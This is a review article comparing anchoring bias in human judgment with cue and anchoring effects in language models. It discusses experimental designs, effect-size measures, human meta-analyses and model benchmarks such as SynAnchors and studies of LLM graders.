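# Anchoring in people and cue effects in language models: how alike they are, and whether human debiasing methods transfer

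## What are anchoring and cue effects, and how are they measured?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical judgments to move towards a number they have just considered, even when that number is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists have found it in general-knowledge quizzes, house valuations, negotiations and criminal sentencing. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show cue effects that look similar, in that a number, an opinion or a suggested answer in their input often shifts the answer they give. Whether it is justified to treat the two as one phenomenon, and to apply remedies developed for people to models, depends partly on what the experiments on each measure.

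In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate various percentages, including the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, the subjects watched the experimenters spin a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. They first said whether the wheel's number was higher or lower than the true percentage, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from that number. For the question about African countries, the median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. According to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, the experimenters had secretly rigged the wheel to stop at one of those two numbers, but the subjects had every reason to think it was random. The wheel's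 number is an anchor, a number that comes before a judgment and may pull the judgment towards it.

Tversky and Kahneman also showed that people can produce their own anchor. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers, which gives a larger result in descending order, and then adjusted too little from that result.

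### Two designs, for people and for models

Most later research copied the wheel experiment's order of questions, asking people first to compare a quantity with the anchor and then to estimate it. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, give the example of asking whether the mean winter temperature in Antarctica is higher or lower than −17 °C, and then asking what it is. To choose sensible anchors, researchers first collect estimates from a calibration group that sees no anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, placed the low anchor at the 15th percentile of their calibration group's estimates and the high anchor at the 85th.

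A problem with the two-step design is that a person who is asked "is it more or less than 65?" may reasonably suppose that the questioner picked 65 because it is near the true answer. This is why experimenters use wheels, dice and written assurances to show that the number is random. But even a subject who believes the number is random has had to consider it as a possible answer, if only for a moment.

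Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested whether a number could influence a judgment without any such comparison. In one of their studies, 549 students received a questionnaire with an "identification number" between 1928 and 1935 on an adhesive note. Some students only checked whether the ink was red or blue. Others checked whether the number exceeded 1920 or 1940, and one group compared it with the number of physicians in the local phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of physicians. The comparison group's average estimate was 755, compared with 221 for students who had received no number. Students who had only checked the ink or the size of the number gave estimates much closer to 221, though most of these groups were still reliably above it. This is the mere-exposure design, and its effects are fragile. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*,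 a meta-analysis of the human literature, reports reduced or null effects for such incidental numbers.

Applying these designs to language models requires some vocabulary. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. Software then selects a fragment, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies. The context is everything the next fragment can depend on, including the prompt, the earlier conversation and what the model has already written. Models first learn to predict text, then go through post-training, in which developers train them to follow instructions and behave as assistants. Many models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that precedes the final answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so a model could in principle supply its own anchor, much as the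 students at the blackboard did.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote prompts for both the two-step and mere-exposure designs. In the two-step version, the model must say in a single word whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. They then ask it for the actual number in the same conversation. In the mere-exposure version, an unrelated sentence ("The slot machine stopped on 114.") precedes a question about the weight of a pelican. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares an anchored prompt with an anchor-free one, whereas most human studies compare a high anchor with a low one.

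An experimenter can give the same model the high anchor, the low anchor and no anchor in separate calls, with nothing carried over between them, whereas a person who has seen the wheel stop at 65 cannot then answer as if it had stopped at 10. But repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to answers from different people. Huang and colleagues query each question up to 100 times per condition, which shows how the model's answers vary on that question but very little about how it would behave on another. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, therefore base their uncertainty estimates on their 20 tasks rather than their 185,271 valid responses.

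The classic experiments may also be in models' training data, so *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses alternative questions and anchor pairs. More broadly, a model that already has the right answer doesn't need to estimate it, and will look immune to anchoring whether or not anchors affect its estimates. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran into this problem with recent systems. After checking for known answers, he dropped the confirmatory anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and for both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

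The slot-machine sentence is also probably not a faithful copy of the adhesive note. Wilson and colleagues gave their students a cover story that explained why the number was there. The slot-machine sentence comes with no explanation, so a model that developers have trained to use what users write may treat it as relevant.

### Kinds of cue

Things other than numbers can also shift a model's answer. A cue is anything in a prompt that suggests an answer without proving it, and cues vary widely in how much a sensible judge could learn from them.

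A random number, such as the slot machine's 114, is the least informative kind of cue. If the prompt makes clear that the number has no bearing on the question, it is an irrelevant anchor and carries no information.

A plausible number with no stated origin, such as the 2,500 fjords, may offer a little information about the true answer, because people who ask questions seldom choose figures arbitrarily.

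Another cue is the user's opinion. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), this is a suggested price, sometimes accompanied by the challenge "Are you sure?" after the model has made its own recommendation. A user who proposes a price may know the market or may be guessing. Deference is a model's movement towards an answer because someone or something in the prompt endorses it, and sycophancy is deference to the user beyond what the user's evidence warrants. When the suggestion follows the model's own answer, the human counterpart is research on advice-taking, in which a judge answers first and then hears a suggestion. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) excluded such studies from their anchoring data in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* because the judge's own first estimate acts as a second anchor.

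A claim with an attributed source can carry even more information, depending on the source. A number is an informative anchor if it comes from someone who might know the answer. Examples are the listing price of a house and, arguably, a prosecutor's demand. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment in which trial judges considered a demand of either 34 or 12 months for the same crime, and the higher demand led to sentences almost 8 months longer. The judges knew that the "prosecutor" was a computer science student, so the demand was much less informative than it would be in court.

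An earlier score may be the most informative cue, since it is someone's judgment of the same item. Kapetanovic and colleagues studied models that grade other models' writing from 0 to 5. Such grading is common in industry, and a previous grade can easily remain in the context when the next grading begins. Their prompt included an attempt number and a line reading "Prior score:" with a value, which the researchers had drawn at random without telling the grading model.

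This ordering is only a rough guide. An opinion from a user who is a pricing specialist is worth more than a figure from an obscure website, and a score for an earlier draft may be worth very little. How much the judge could learn from a cue also depends on the wording around the number. Jhang presents identical numbers in two ways, as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as a figure from a "reliable reference source". The difference between the two responses isolates the effect of the source.

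### The anchoring index, relative error and Hedges' g

The simplest test of anchoring checks only the direction of the effect. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) counts answers as anchored if they are significantly higher after a high hint than after a low one. Researchers commonly use three measures of the effect's size, which can give quite different impressions of the same data.

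The anchoring index goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman:

anchoring index = (median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means no effect, and 1 means full adoption of the anchors. In an invented example, the anchors are 100 and 500 and the median answers are 180 and 340. The answers differ by 160 and the anchors by 400, so the index is 160/400 = 0.40. For the African countries question, the index is 20/55, or about 0.36.

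Suppose further that the median answer without any anchor would have been 200. Then the low anchor moved the answer by 20 out of a possible 100, while the high anchor moved it by 140 out of a possible 300. The index of 0.40 averages a weak pull and a rather strong one. It also depends on where the experimenter puts the anchors. If a high anchor of 1,300 had produced the same median of 340, the index would have fallen to 160/1,200, or 0.13. Two studies are therefore comparable on this measure only if the experimenters chose their anchors in a similar way, which is the reason for fixing anchors at percentiles of a calibration group.

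Researchers have adapted the index to suit models. Jhang uses logarithms of the answers and anchors, so that a doubling counts the same whether the quantity is in tens or in millions. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value, because some models' answers moved away from the anchors on a few questions. Unfortunately, movement away from an anchor then counts toward the average as if it were anchoring. They count a question as anchored if the difference is statistically significant and the index exceeds 0.4, the lower end of the 0.4 to 0.6 range they cite for people. The invented example falls just short of this cut-off. The percentage of questions reported to "show anchoring" therefore depends partly on where the cut-off is set.

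For mere exposure there is often no high and low anchor to compare, only an answer with the stray number and an answer without it. Huang and colleagues use relative error, the average proportional change from the unanchored answer:

relative error = average of |anchored answer − unanchored answer| ÷ |unanchored answer|

If the unanchored answer is 200 and the anchored answer 340, the relative error is 140/200 = 0.70. Despite its name, the measure does not compare either answer with the true value. It also does not show whether the answer moved towards the anchor or away from it, because an anchored answer of 60 would score 0.70 too, wherever the anchor was. Random variation also affects the score. If a model with no anchor answered 150 half the time and 250 the other half, pairs of its answers would have an average relative error of about 0.27, which is above the threshold of 0.2 that Huang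 and colleagues use. They also require a significant paired difference, which should exclude most such cases, but relative error alone does not measure pull towards an anchor.

Hedges' g is the usual currency of meta-analysis. It divides the difference between two group means by their pooled standard deviation, which is roughly the typical spread of answers within a group, and applies a small-sample correction:

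g = (mean with high anchor − mean with low anchor) ÷ pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3/(4N − 9))

where N is the total number of answers. The correction matters little beyond a few dozen answers. Cohen's d, which Kapetanovic and colleagues report, is essentially the same quantity without it. If the invented answers of 180 and 340 are means as well as medians, and the spread within each group is 200, then g is about 0.8, close to the 0.825 that *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* gives for people. If the spread is 20, g is about 8. The anchoring index is 0.40 in both cases.

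People and models are hard to compare on Hedges' g because the spread it divides by has a different source in each. In a human study, the spread comes largely from differences between people in what they know and how they guess. In a model's answers to one question, it comes from the random selection of text fragments. A developer can reduce that randomness to almost nothing, which makes g very large or undefined. Standardised effects can also rank models differently from raw shifts, as the results of Kapetanovic and colleagues show. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest raw shift, 0.71 points on the five-point scale, with a standardised effect of 0.44. The small model Llama 3.2 3B shifted by only 0.25 points but had a standardised effect of 0.71.

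All of these also measure groups of answers, and they give little information about individual people. Röseler and colleagues gathered 41 human studies with several anchoring questions each and found that a person's susceptibility on one question barely predicted their susceptibility on another, with an average correlation of about 0.13. There may be no people who are consistently easier to anchor than others, and if there are, the standard questions do not identify them.

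### When following a cue is an error

None of these measures shows whether it was a mistake to give the anchor weight. The trial judges' sentences differed by almost 8 months when the demands differed by 22 months, which gives an index of roughly 0.36. The index for the wheel of fortune is the same, even though it would be quite defensible to give some weight to a real prosecutor's demand but none to a number from a wheel.

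The point can be made exact in a simple case. Suppose a judge's answer is a weighted average of the judge's own estimate and the cue, with weight w on the cue. If w is the same for high and low cues, the anchoring index is simply w. Suppose also that the two sources of information are unbiased and that their errors are independent. The most accurate average then has

w = (variance of own errors) ÷ (variance of own errors + variance of the cue's errors)

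If the judge's own estimates have a standard error of 100 and the cue's is 200, the right weight for the cue is 10,000/50,000, or 0.2. If the cue's standard error is 50, the right weight is 0.8, and if the cue is a random draw, it is zero. An index of 0.40 is therefore twice the right weight in the first case, half of it in the second, and unjustified in the third. In-context updating, a model's revision of its answer in light of information in the prompt, is an error only when it gives the cue too much or too little weight. Studies of anchoring rarely look for too little.

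A changed answer is direct evidence that the judge erred only when the cue is obviously irrelevant. Changes are harder to interpret when the experimenter knows something that the judge does not. Jhang designed the "reliable reference source" to be always wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that relies on it loses accuracy while doing what the wording recommends. Jhang also points out that a model that has the correct answer may reasonably ignore both the random number and the reference source. The effect of random prior scores is harder still to interpret. Kapetanovic and colleagues show that the grades depended on these scores, which is a defect in a system whose operators assume independence. But a grader who takes an apparently real earlier grade into account is not obviously irrational, and the researchers note that seeing earlier scores can sometimes help calibration among human raters,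 whose individual ratings are noisy.

Even for those cues, effect size is only a small part of the comparison between people and models. The comparison also includes moderators, which are conditions that make an effect stronger or weaker, such as how much the judge already knows. It includes whether the effect lasts beyond the conversation or the afternoon, and what causes it. After hearing "2500", a person might picture a long, jagged coastline, while a model might only become more likely to produce digits resembling 2500. Both could have an index of 0.40, but a remedy that works by changing what the person pictures might do nothing for the model.

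## How large is anchoring in people and in language models?

Anchoring in people is large on average, but its size depends heavily on the kind of number involved, and stray or invisible numbers may have no effect at all. The effect varies even more in language models. Depending on the question, a model's answer may be unaffected by the anchor or almost identical to it. This makes it hard to give a single figure for either people or models. Psychologists most often quote a standardised effect size, which is the least suitable figure for comparing the two.

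### The size of the effect in people

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* gives the most comprehensive estimate, an average Hedges' g of 0.825 across 2,601 effect sizes. If answers follow a bell curve, a g of this size means that a random person from the high-anchor group gives a higher answer than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if anchors had no effect. About half of the effect sizes (1,280) compare a high anchor with a low one. The rest presumably compare an anchored group with an unanchored one, which should give smaller differences because an anchor shifts only one group's answers.

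The 95% confidence interval, 0.765 to 0.884, describes only the average effect. The meta-analysis also reports an I² of 93.73%, which means that about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Studies of anchoring differ in their questions, anchors and instructions, and these differences evidently affect the results a great deal. A new study could easily have a true effect far outside the interval, so it means little whether a model's effect falls inside or outside it.

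Publication bias also inflates the published average, because journals accept significant results more readily than null ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* describes the bias in this literature as "extensive" but finds that the effect remains large after correcting for it. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, had 2,603 effect sizes and almost the same average, and reported "only a small reduction" from the corrections. The two descriptions are compatible but differ in emphasis. Correction methods tend to be unreliable when true effects vary as much as they do here, so evidence that does not depend on them is useful.

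In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) tried to replicate 13 psychological effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 27 in laboratories and 9 online. They reported every result in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. For anchoring, they used four questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman but changed the procedure. They told participants something true, such as either that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet or that it is lower than 45,500 feet, and then asked for the height, without first asking them to compare it with the anchor. All 36 samples showed a significant effect in the expected direction on all four questions.

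For each question, the table compares a rough anchoring index calculated from the Many Labs averages with the index from Jacowitz and Kahneman's original medians.

| Question | Low and high anchor | Mean answers, Many Labs | Index, Many Labs | Index, original | Cohen's d, Many Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 2.42 |
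| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 and 45,500 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million and 3.00 million | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

People who were told that more than 100 babies are born each day gave an average answer about one-eighth as high as people who were told that the number is fewer than 50,000. In both studies, the index varies considerably between questions and is smallest for the distance from San Francisco to New York. The samples differed by more than chance would explain, even though the procedure was identical. Klein and colleagues suggest this may be due to differences in what participants knew about Everest, Chicago and New York.

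However, Many Labs is weaker evidence for anchoring on irrelevant numbers than it may appear. Its anchors were true statements, and a person with no idea how high Everest is learns something from hearing that it is lower than 45,500 feet. If that person also assumes that nobody would mention such a limit unless it were reasonably close, an answer of 34,500 feet is not foolish. The project confirms that a number can shift estimates a long way, but it doesn't show how much of the shift would remain if people were certain the number was irrelevant.

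### Prices, stray numbers and invisible numbers

Experiments on prices give some idea of how people respond to a number they can see is irrelevant. In a well-known 2003 experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 MBA students whether they would buy products such as a cordless keyboard or a bottle of wine at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered considerably more. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis rolled dice in front of 79 students to set the anchors, asked for selling prices, and found practically no effect. Ioannidis and colleagues also used dice in 2020 and found no effect on the price at which people would sell a bottle of wine.

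*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of what people are willing to pay or accept, using the correlation between the anchor and the price as its measure. It found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. By convention, a moderate correlation is around 0.3, which corresponds to a g of roughly 0.6. On that reading, anchoring on prices is real but somewhat weaker than the average for anchoring in general. The dice experiments suggest that it may be even weaker, or absent, when the anchor is visibly random, but they also differed from the 2003 experiment in that participants were asked about selling rather than buying.

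The evidence is weaker for numbers that people merely happen to see. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, published a reanalysis of studies on these incidental anchors. It uses a standard correction for publication bias, which plots each study's effect against its sampling error, fits a line, and extends the line to a hypothetical study with no sampling error. If small studies are published only when their effects are large, the line slopes, and its value at zero sampling error is a better estimate than the average effect. Here that value was 0.039 with a standard error of 0.058, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest effect compatible with that result is about 0.15.

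Numbers that people cannot consciously see seem to have no anchoring effect. An earlier experiment reported that digits flashed too briefly for awareness could act as anchors. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* entry, in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 paper in which Röseler and colleagues failed to reproduce this in two close, preregistered attempts with very large samples. They found no sign of an effect even after they excluded extreme answers and accounted for whether participants had noticed the flickering.

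There is therefore no single human figure to compare a model with. When people consider a number as a possible answer, the anchoring index is often between 0.3 and 0.9. When the number is visibly random, the index may be anywhere from about zero to 0.36, the figure from the wheel-of-fortune experiment. When the number happens to be in view but isn't part of the question, the best guess is very close to zero.

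### Do most models match or exceed people?

Huang and colleagues make the most direct claim about relative size. Their dataset, SynAnchors, contains 60 questions for the two-step design and 40 for the stray-number design. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a long chain of thought, drafted candidate questions. Human annotators kept those that models were unlikely to have memorised, and they looked up the true answers. Topics include how much water avocado farming uses each year and how far the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. Eleven models, most from 2024 and all now old, answered each question 100 times per condition, except for Qwen3-235B, which answered 30 times because of the cost.

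| Model | Anchoring index, two-step | Two-step questions anchored | Relative error, stray number | Stray-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 0.623 | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 0.230 | 34.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 0.299 | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.540 | 61.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 0.164 | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 0.233 | 35.0% |
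| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.270 | 29.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 0.332 | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 0.114 | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.321 | 33.3% | 0.080 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 0.112 | 15.0% |

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that small models had roughly the same anchoring index as people and that the best models of the time had a lower one. They give 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual index in people and conclude that most models show the same level of anchoring or a more serious one. This is true of six of the eleven models they tested. Four of the six fall inside the human range, and the other two exceed it by less than 0.02. The five models below 0.4 include the three strongest, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. The slim majority depends on which models they chose to test, since they class seven of the eleven as tiny or light. For three of the six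 models at or above 0.4, at least 10% of the results were invalid.

Even this summary relies on the human range, which is based on fairly little evidence. Huang and colleagues cite three studies for it: Jacowitz and Kahneman's, a 2022 study by Zong and Guo of how consumers judge prices, and a large-scale experiment that Yasseri and Reher published in 2022 as *Fooled by facts*. None of them used the SynAnchors questions, and Huang and colleagues did not put those questions to people. The range can also only refer to averages over many questions. Jacowitz and Kahneman's medians for the length of the Mississippi were 300 miles after an anchor of 70 and 1,500 miles after an anchor of 2,000, which gives an index of 0.62. Across this question and the four that Many Labs borrowed from the same study, the index ranges from 0.31 to 0.93. A different selection of questions could easily move a human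 average above or below the 0.4 to 0.6 range.

The anchors also differ in how far apart they are. Jacowitz and Kahneman took theirs from the low and high ends of people's unaided guesses, so their high anchor for births was 500 times their low one. In SynAnchors, every anchor for the two-step questions lies between half and twice the true value. The answer to the avocado question, for example, is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and its anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion.

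When anchors are this close together, small changes in the answer produce a large index. The anchors for the price of a cinema ticket are $12.13 and $21.22, a gap of $9.09. Suppose a model replies $15 after the low anchor and $20 after the high one, both ordinary round prices. Its index is 5/9.09, or 0.55, well within the human range. If the anchors had been $5 and $50, the same replies would have given an index of 0.11. But close anchors are also more believable, and perhaps people would adopt them more fully too, which we can't know without human answers to the same questions.

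### What the SynAnchors scoring adds and removes

Huang and colleagues' processing of the answers affects the results in several ways, not all in the same direction. They take the absolute value of each question's index, so random variation raises the average instead of cancelling out. Suppose a model is not anchored, and its answers to a question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the gap between the anchors. The medians of two sets of 100 answers will still differ slightly by chance, and by a rough calculation the absolute index will average about 0.07. With 30 answers per set, as for Qwen3-235B, it will average about 0.13. This is too little to explain indices of 0.3 or more, but small indices are probably a little too high, and Qwen3-235B's score is not quite comparable with the others.

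Huang and colleagues also count any index above 1.0 as 1.0. This stops a few extreme questions from dominating the average, and it lowers the scores of models whose answers overshoot the anchors. The cap probably matters most for the smallest models, which have the highest indices.

Before any of these calculations, they discard the largest 15% and the smallest 15% of the answers, following a practice in human studies. This doesn't change the median, but for answers on a bell curve it cuts the standard deviation by nearly half, which makes the significance test much too easy to pass. The test has little influence on the percentages in the table, though, because a question must also have an index above 0.4 to count as anchored.

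The stray-number results need more caution. A prompt might begin with "The number of socks in your drawer: 939" and then ask how many billions of trees there are in the Amazon rainforest. Llama-3.2-1B counted as anchored on two thirds of such questions, whereas incidental numbers seem to have almost no effect on people. But small models' apparently greater suggestibility may not come from the number itself. Huang and colleagues compared prompts with and without the sentence, and a small model's answer could change simply because an odd sentence about socks came first. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same sentence with a high number, a low number, and preferably no number. The relative error can't separate them because it ignores the direction of the change.

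This hardly matters for the stronger models, which show much less of an effect to explain. Qwen3-235B showed the effect on 2 of the 40 questions and GPT-4o on about one in eight. In people, too, numbers they merely come across have far less influence than numbers they consider as answers. People and the better models are therefore at least broadly alike in which kind of number has more effect, even though the effect sizes are not on a common scale.

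### Recent models and random numbers

Jhang measured anchoring in newer models in October and November 2026, following a plan he had published in advance. He started with the 60 SynAnchors two-step questions but could use only 36. Nineteen had no factual answer because they asked about things such as personal preferences or bargaining, three had ambiguous units or quantities, and two had clearly questionable true values. The questions without factual answers are a significant weakness in the original results. For example, a model asked what it would pay for a cinema ticket has no budget or particular cinema to consider, and the anchor is a fairly good hint about what sort of cinema the questioner has in mind.

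The main experiment used 50 questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 that Jhang wrote. For each question, the high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. In the condition with irrelevant anchors, the prompt described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the quantity was higher or lower than that number. Jhang asked the model each question in a fresh conversation. Unlike Huang and colleagues, he kept the sign of the index, so movements away from the anchor reduced the average.

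When he asked for a single direct answer, the models differed greatly. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that he ran without a chain of thought, had an average index of about 0.946. Since the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, its answers after the high anchor were typically 2.15 times those after the low anchor. It practically repeated a number that the prompt had described as random. The much larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.039, so its answers after the two anchors differed by only about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average indices.

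GPT-6.1 Sol may show little anchoring on irrelevant numbers because it was one of the models that could already answer too many of the questions. Its results are therefore not good evidence that such anchoring has largely disappeared from the best models. Jhang's screening removed all of its confirmatory tests, not just the questions it could already answer, so there is no clean figure for how much a random number shifts its answers when they are uncertain.

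Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed the screening, and their results are more informative. The preregistered test did not detect an effect of the random number in either model. Jhang notes that this does not prove the effect is absent. He had set an index of 0.10 as the smallest effect worth caring about, and a test with 50 questions could miss a real effect of about that size. But an effect as large as the wheel of fortune's 0.36 seems unlikely for either model, at least on these questions.

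AnchorBench, another 2026 benchmark, by Borjigin, Hermann, Cyron and Aydin, also separates irrelevant anchors from plausible ones. It does this across several "prompt pathways", presumably different routes by which a number can reach the model. Jhang describes it as the closest to his own design. Separating the two kinds of anchor is sensible, since an average over both would combine cases where a model should ignore the number with cases where it perhaps should not.

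### Averages can hide all-or-nothing behaviour

How strongly an anchor affects gpt-oss-120b depends on the question, so its low index in Jhang's study does not mean that it is hard to anchor in general. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the same model on well-known general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities, with 150 to 160 items in each condition. On the general-knowledge questions, the median index was 0.000, as the model gave the answer it had learned and the anchor made no difference. On the invented quantities, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model essentially returned the anchor. The results were much the same whether or not the prompt named the anchoring experiment or assigned the model an agreeable personality.

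*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* gives equal weight to two interpretations of the second result. It may be extreme anchoring, or it may be an arguably rational choice, because when a quantity is invented, the anchor is the only information in the prompt. The clearer difference from people is that gpt-oss-120b either ignored the anchor or adopted it on these two sets of questions. People who know something about Everest, but not its height, give answers somewhere between their own guess and the anchor.

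However, Jhang found an index close to zero for the same model, gpt-oss-120b. His questions had real answers, though his screening did not find that the model knew too many of them. Perhaps it knew enough to make its own estimate and treated a randomly generated number as worthless, as the prompt implied it should. If so, the near-total adoption on invented quantities depends on the model having no better information, and perhaps also on the number not being labeled as something to disregard. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

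All-or-nothing behaviour is a serious problem for comparisons of averages. A model might have learned the answers to half of a set of questions and none of the answers to the other half. If its anchoring index is 0 on the first half and 0.95 on the second, its average is 0.475, which is exactly GPT-4o-mini's score on SynAnchors and near the middle of the supposed human range. But on every question, the model would behave differently from a typical group of people in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study.

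It is not clear how far this applies to the models in SynAnchors. DeepSeek-R1 had an average index of only 0.278 but exceeded 0.4 on 19 of the 60 questions, so its anchoring varied a good deal from question to question. Averages for people also hide variation. A group median of 34,500 feet for Everest is consistent with everyone compromising, or with some people staying near the anchor while others ignore it. Determining whether models and people are anchored in the same way would require the distribution of answers to each question, which an average index does not preserve.

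A model's index also varies between tasks. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) describes a simulated pricing decision in which GPT-4o set the launch price of a new smartwatch after seeing a low or a high number. Its index was 13.12%, or about 0.13, well under half of the 0.340 that Huang and colleagues found for a model of the same name. The ratio between the indices for the two tasks is as large as the ratio between those of the most and least anchored models in SynAnchors.

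### Why Hedges' g misleads

Using a standardised effect size makes the comparison worse, because although it does not depend on the distance between the anchors, it does depend on the spread of the answers. If the answers have a standard deviation of 10, a shift of 2 units gives a g of 0.2, which psychologists would call small. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same shift gives a g of 4, which is larger than almost any effect in psychology.

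People usually differ from each other much more than repeated answers from one model do, and this can distort comparisons based on Cohen's d. In the Many Labs results, the average answers to the question about births differed by 23,500 and d was 2.42, which implies a standard deviation of about 9,700. If a hypothetical model had a standard deviation of 500 and its answers shifted by the same 23,500, d would be 47. If its answers shifted by only 1,000, the anchoring index would be 0.02, meaning the model was barely anchored, but d would still be 2, not far below the human figure.

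The anchoring index and d can also disagree when two human studies are compared. The anchoring index was lower on all four Many Labs questions than in Jacowitz and Kahneman's original experiment. But Klein and colleagues report effect sizes (d) of 1.17 to 2.42, compared with 0.93 for the original, and conclude that the original study underestimated the effect. Part of the reason for the disagreement is that the 0.93 comes from an average correlation over 15 questions in a different design. The new procedure may also have reduced the spread of answers, which can make d larger even if the anchor moves people less. Many Labs participants who had just been told that Everest is lower than 45,500 feet would not guess 60,000, as participants in the original experiment could.

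Which model appears most biased can depend on how much each model's grades vary. Kapetanovic and colleagues found a reliable change in grades for seven of the eight models they tested when the prompt included a random earlier score and other details of a supposed previous attempt. Their raw and standardised figures imply that the grades of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which shifted the most in points, had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, compared with only about 0.35 for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama ranks first when the shifts are standardised, mainly because its grades varied so little. The shift in points is more useful to an operator who wants to know how wrong the grades might be. Neither measure isolates the effect of the earlier score, because the other added details may also have changed the grades.

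The smartwatch experiment is the extreme case. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports 20 runs with each anchor for five models, 200 queries in total. GPT-4.5 had an index of 5.67%, lower than GPT-4o's. The other three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar, each gave the same answer in every run with either anchor. Both the difference between anchors and the standard deviation were therefore zero, which makes Hedges' g undefined. If one of these models had consistently raised its price by one dollar after the high anchor, g would have been infinite.

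Identical answers are also weaker evidence of immunity than they look. Twenty copies of the same price are effectively one observation, and a different product or a more extreme anchor might still have changed the answer. Because prices tend to settle at conventional points, a model that would otherwise value a watch at $290 after one anchor and $305 after the other might well recommend $299 both times. The anchor would then have affected the model's valuation without changing its recommendation.

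A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and anchors, and report the shift on each question in the original units. If researchers need a standardised figure, for instance to average over births and miles, they should divide both shifts by the same spread. The spread among people is a natural choice, because it does not shrink when a developer makes a model's answers less random. On the births question, the hypothetical model that moved by 1,000 would then score 1,000/9,700, or about 0.1, against 2.42 for people. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Jhang gave their anchoring questions to people, so their results cannot yet be put on this scale.

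## Do the same conditions strengthen and weaken it?

On current evidence, only some conditions do. Anchors tend to have more effect on both people and models when uncertainty about the answer is high, and plainly irrelevant numbers have less effect on people and the stronger models. But researchers have studied several other moderators in people without running comparable tests in models, and one of the most familiar, distraction, has no obvious equivalent in a model. Comparing moderators is easier than comparing effect sizes because we only need to know whether a condition strengthens or weakens the effect in people and in models, without putting the effects on a common scale.

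Much of what psychologists believe about moderators comes from comparing separate studies, which may differ in other ways too. Studies that pay participants for accuracy, for example, may also use different questions from studies that don't. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment meant to avoid this problem. The researchers gave 1,968 people high or low anchors and varied the conditions within one project, so that they could attribute differences in the effect to those conditions.

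Anchoring was stronger when a second task took up part of people's attention (cognitive load) and when the anchors were more extreme. It was weaker after a debiasing intervention and when the anchor told people less about the answer. It changed little or not at all with the precision of the anchor, information about which side of the anchor the answer lay on, incentives, or a page break between the anchor and the estimate. People who thought they knew more about a subject also showed less anchoring, but this is only a correlation, so something else about those people could explain it.

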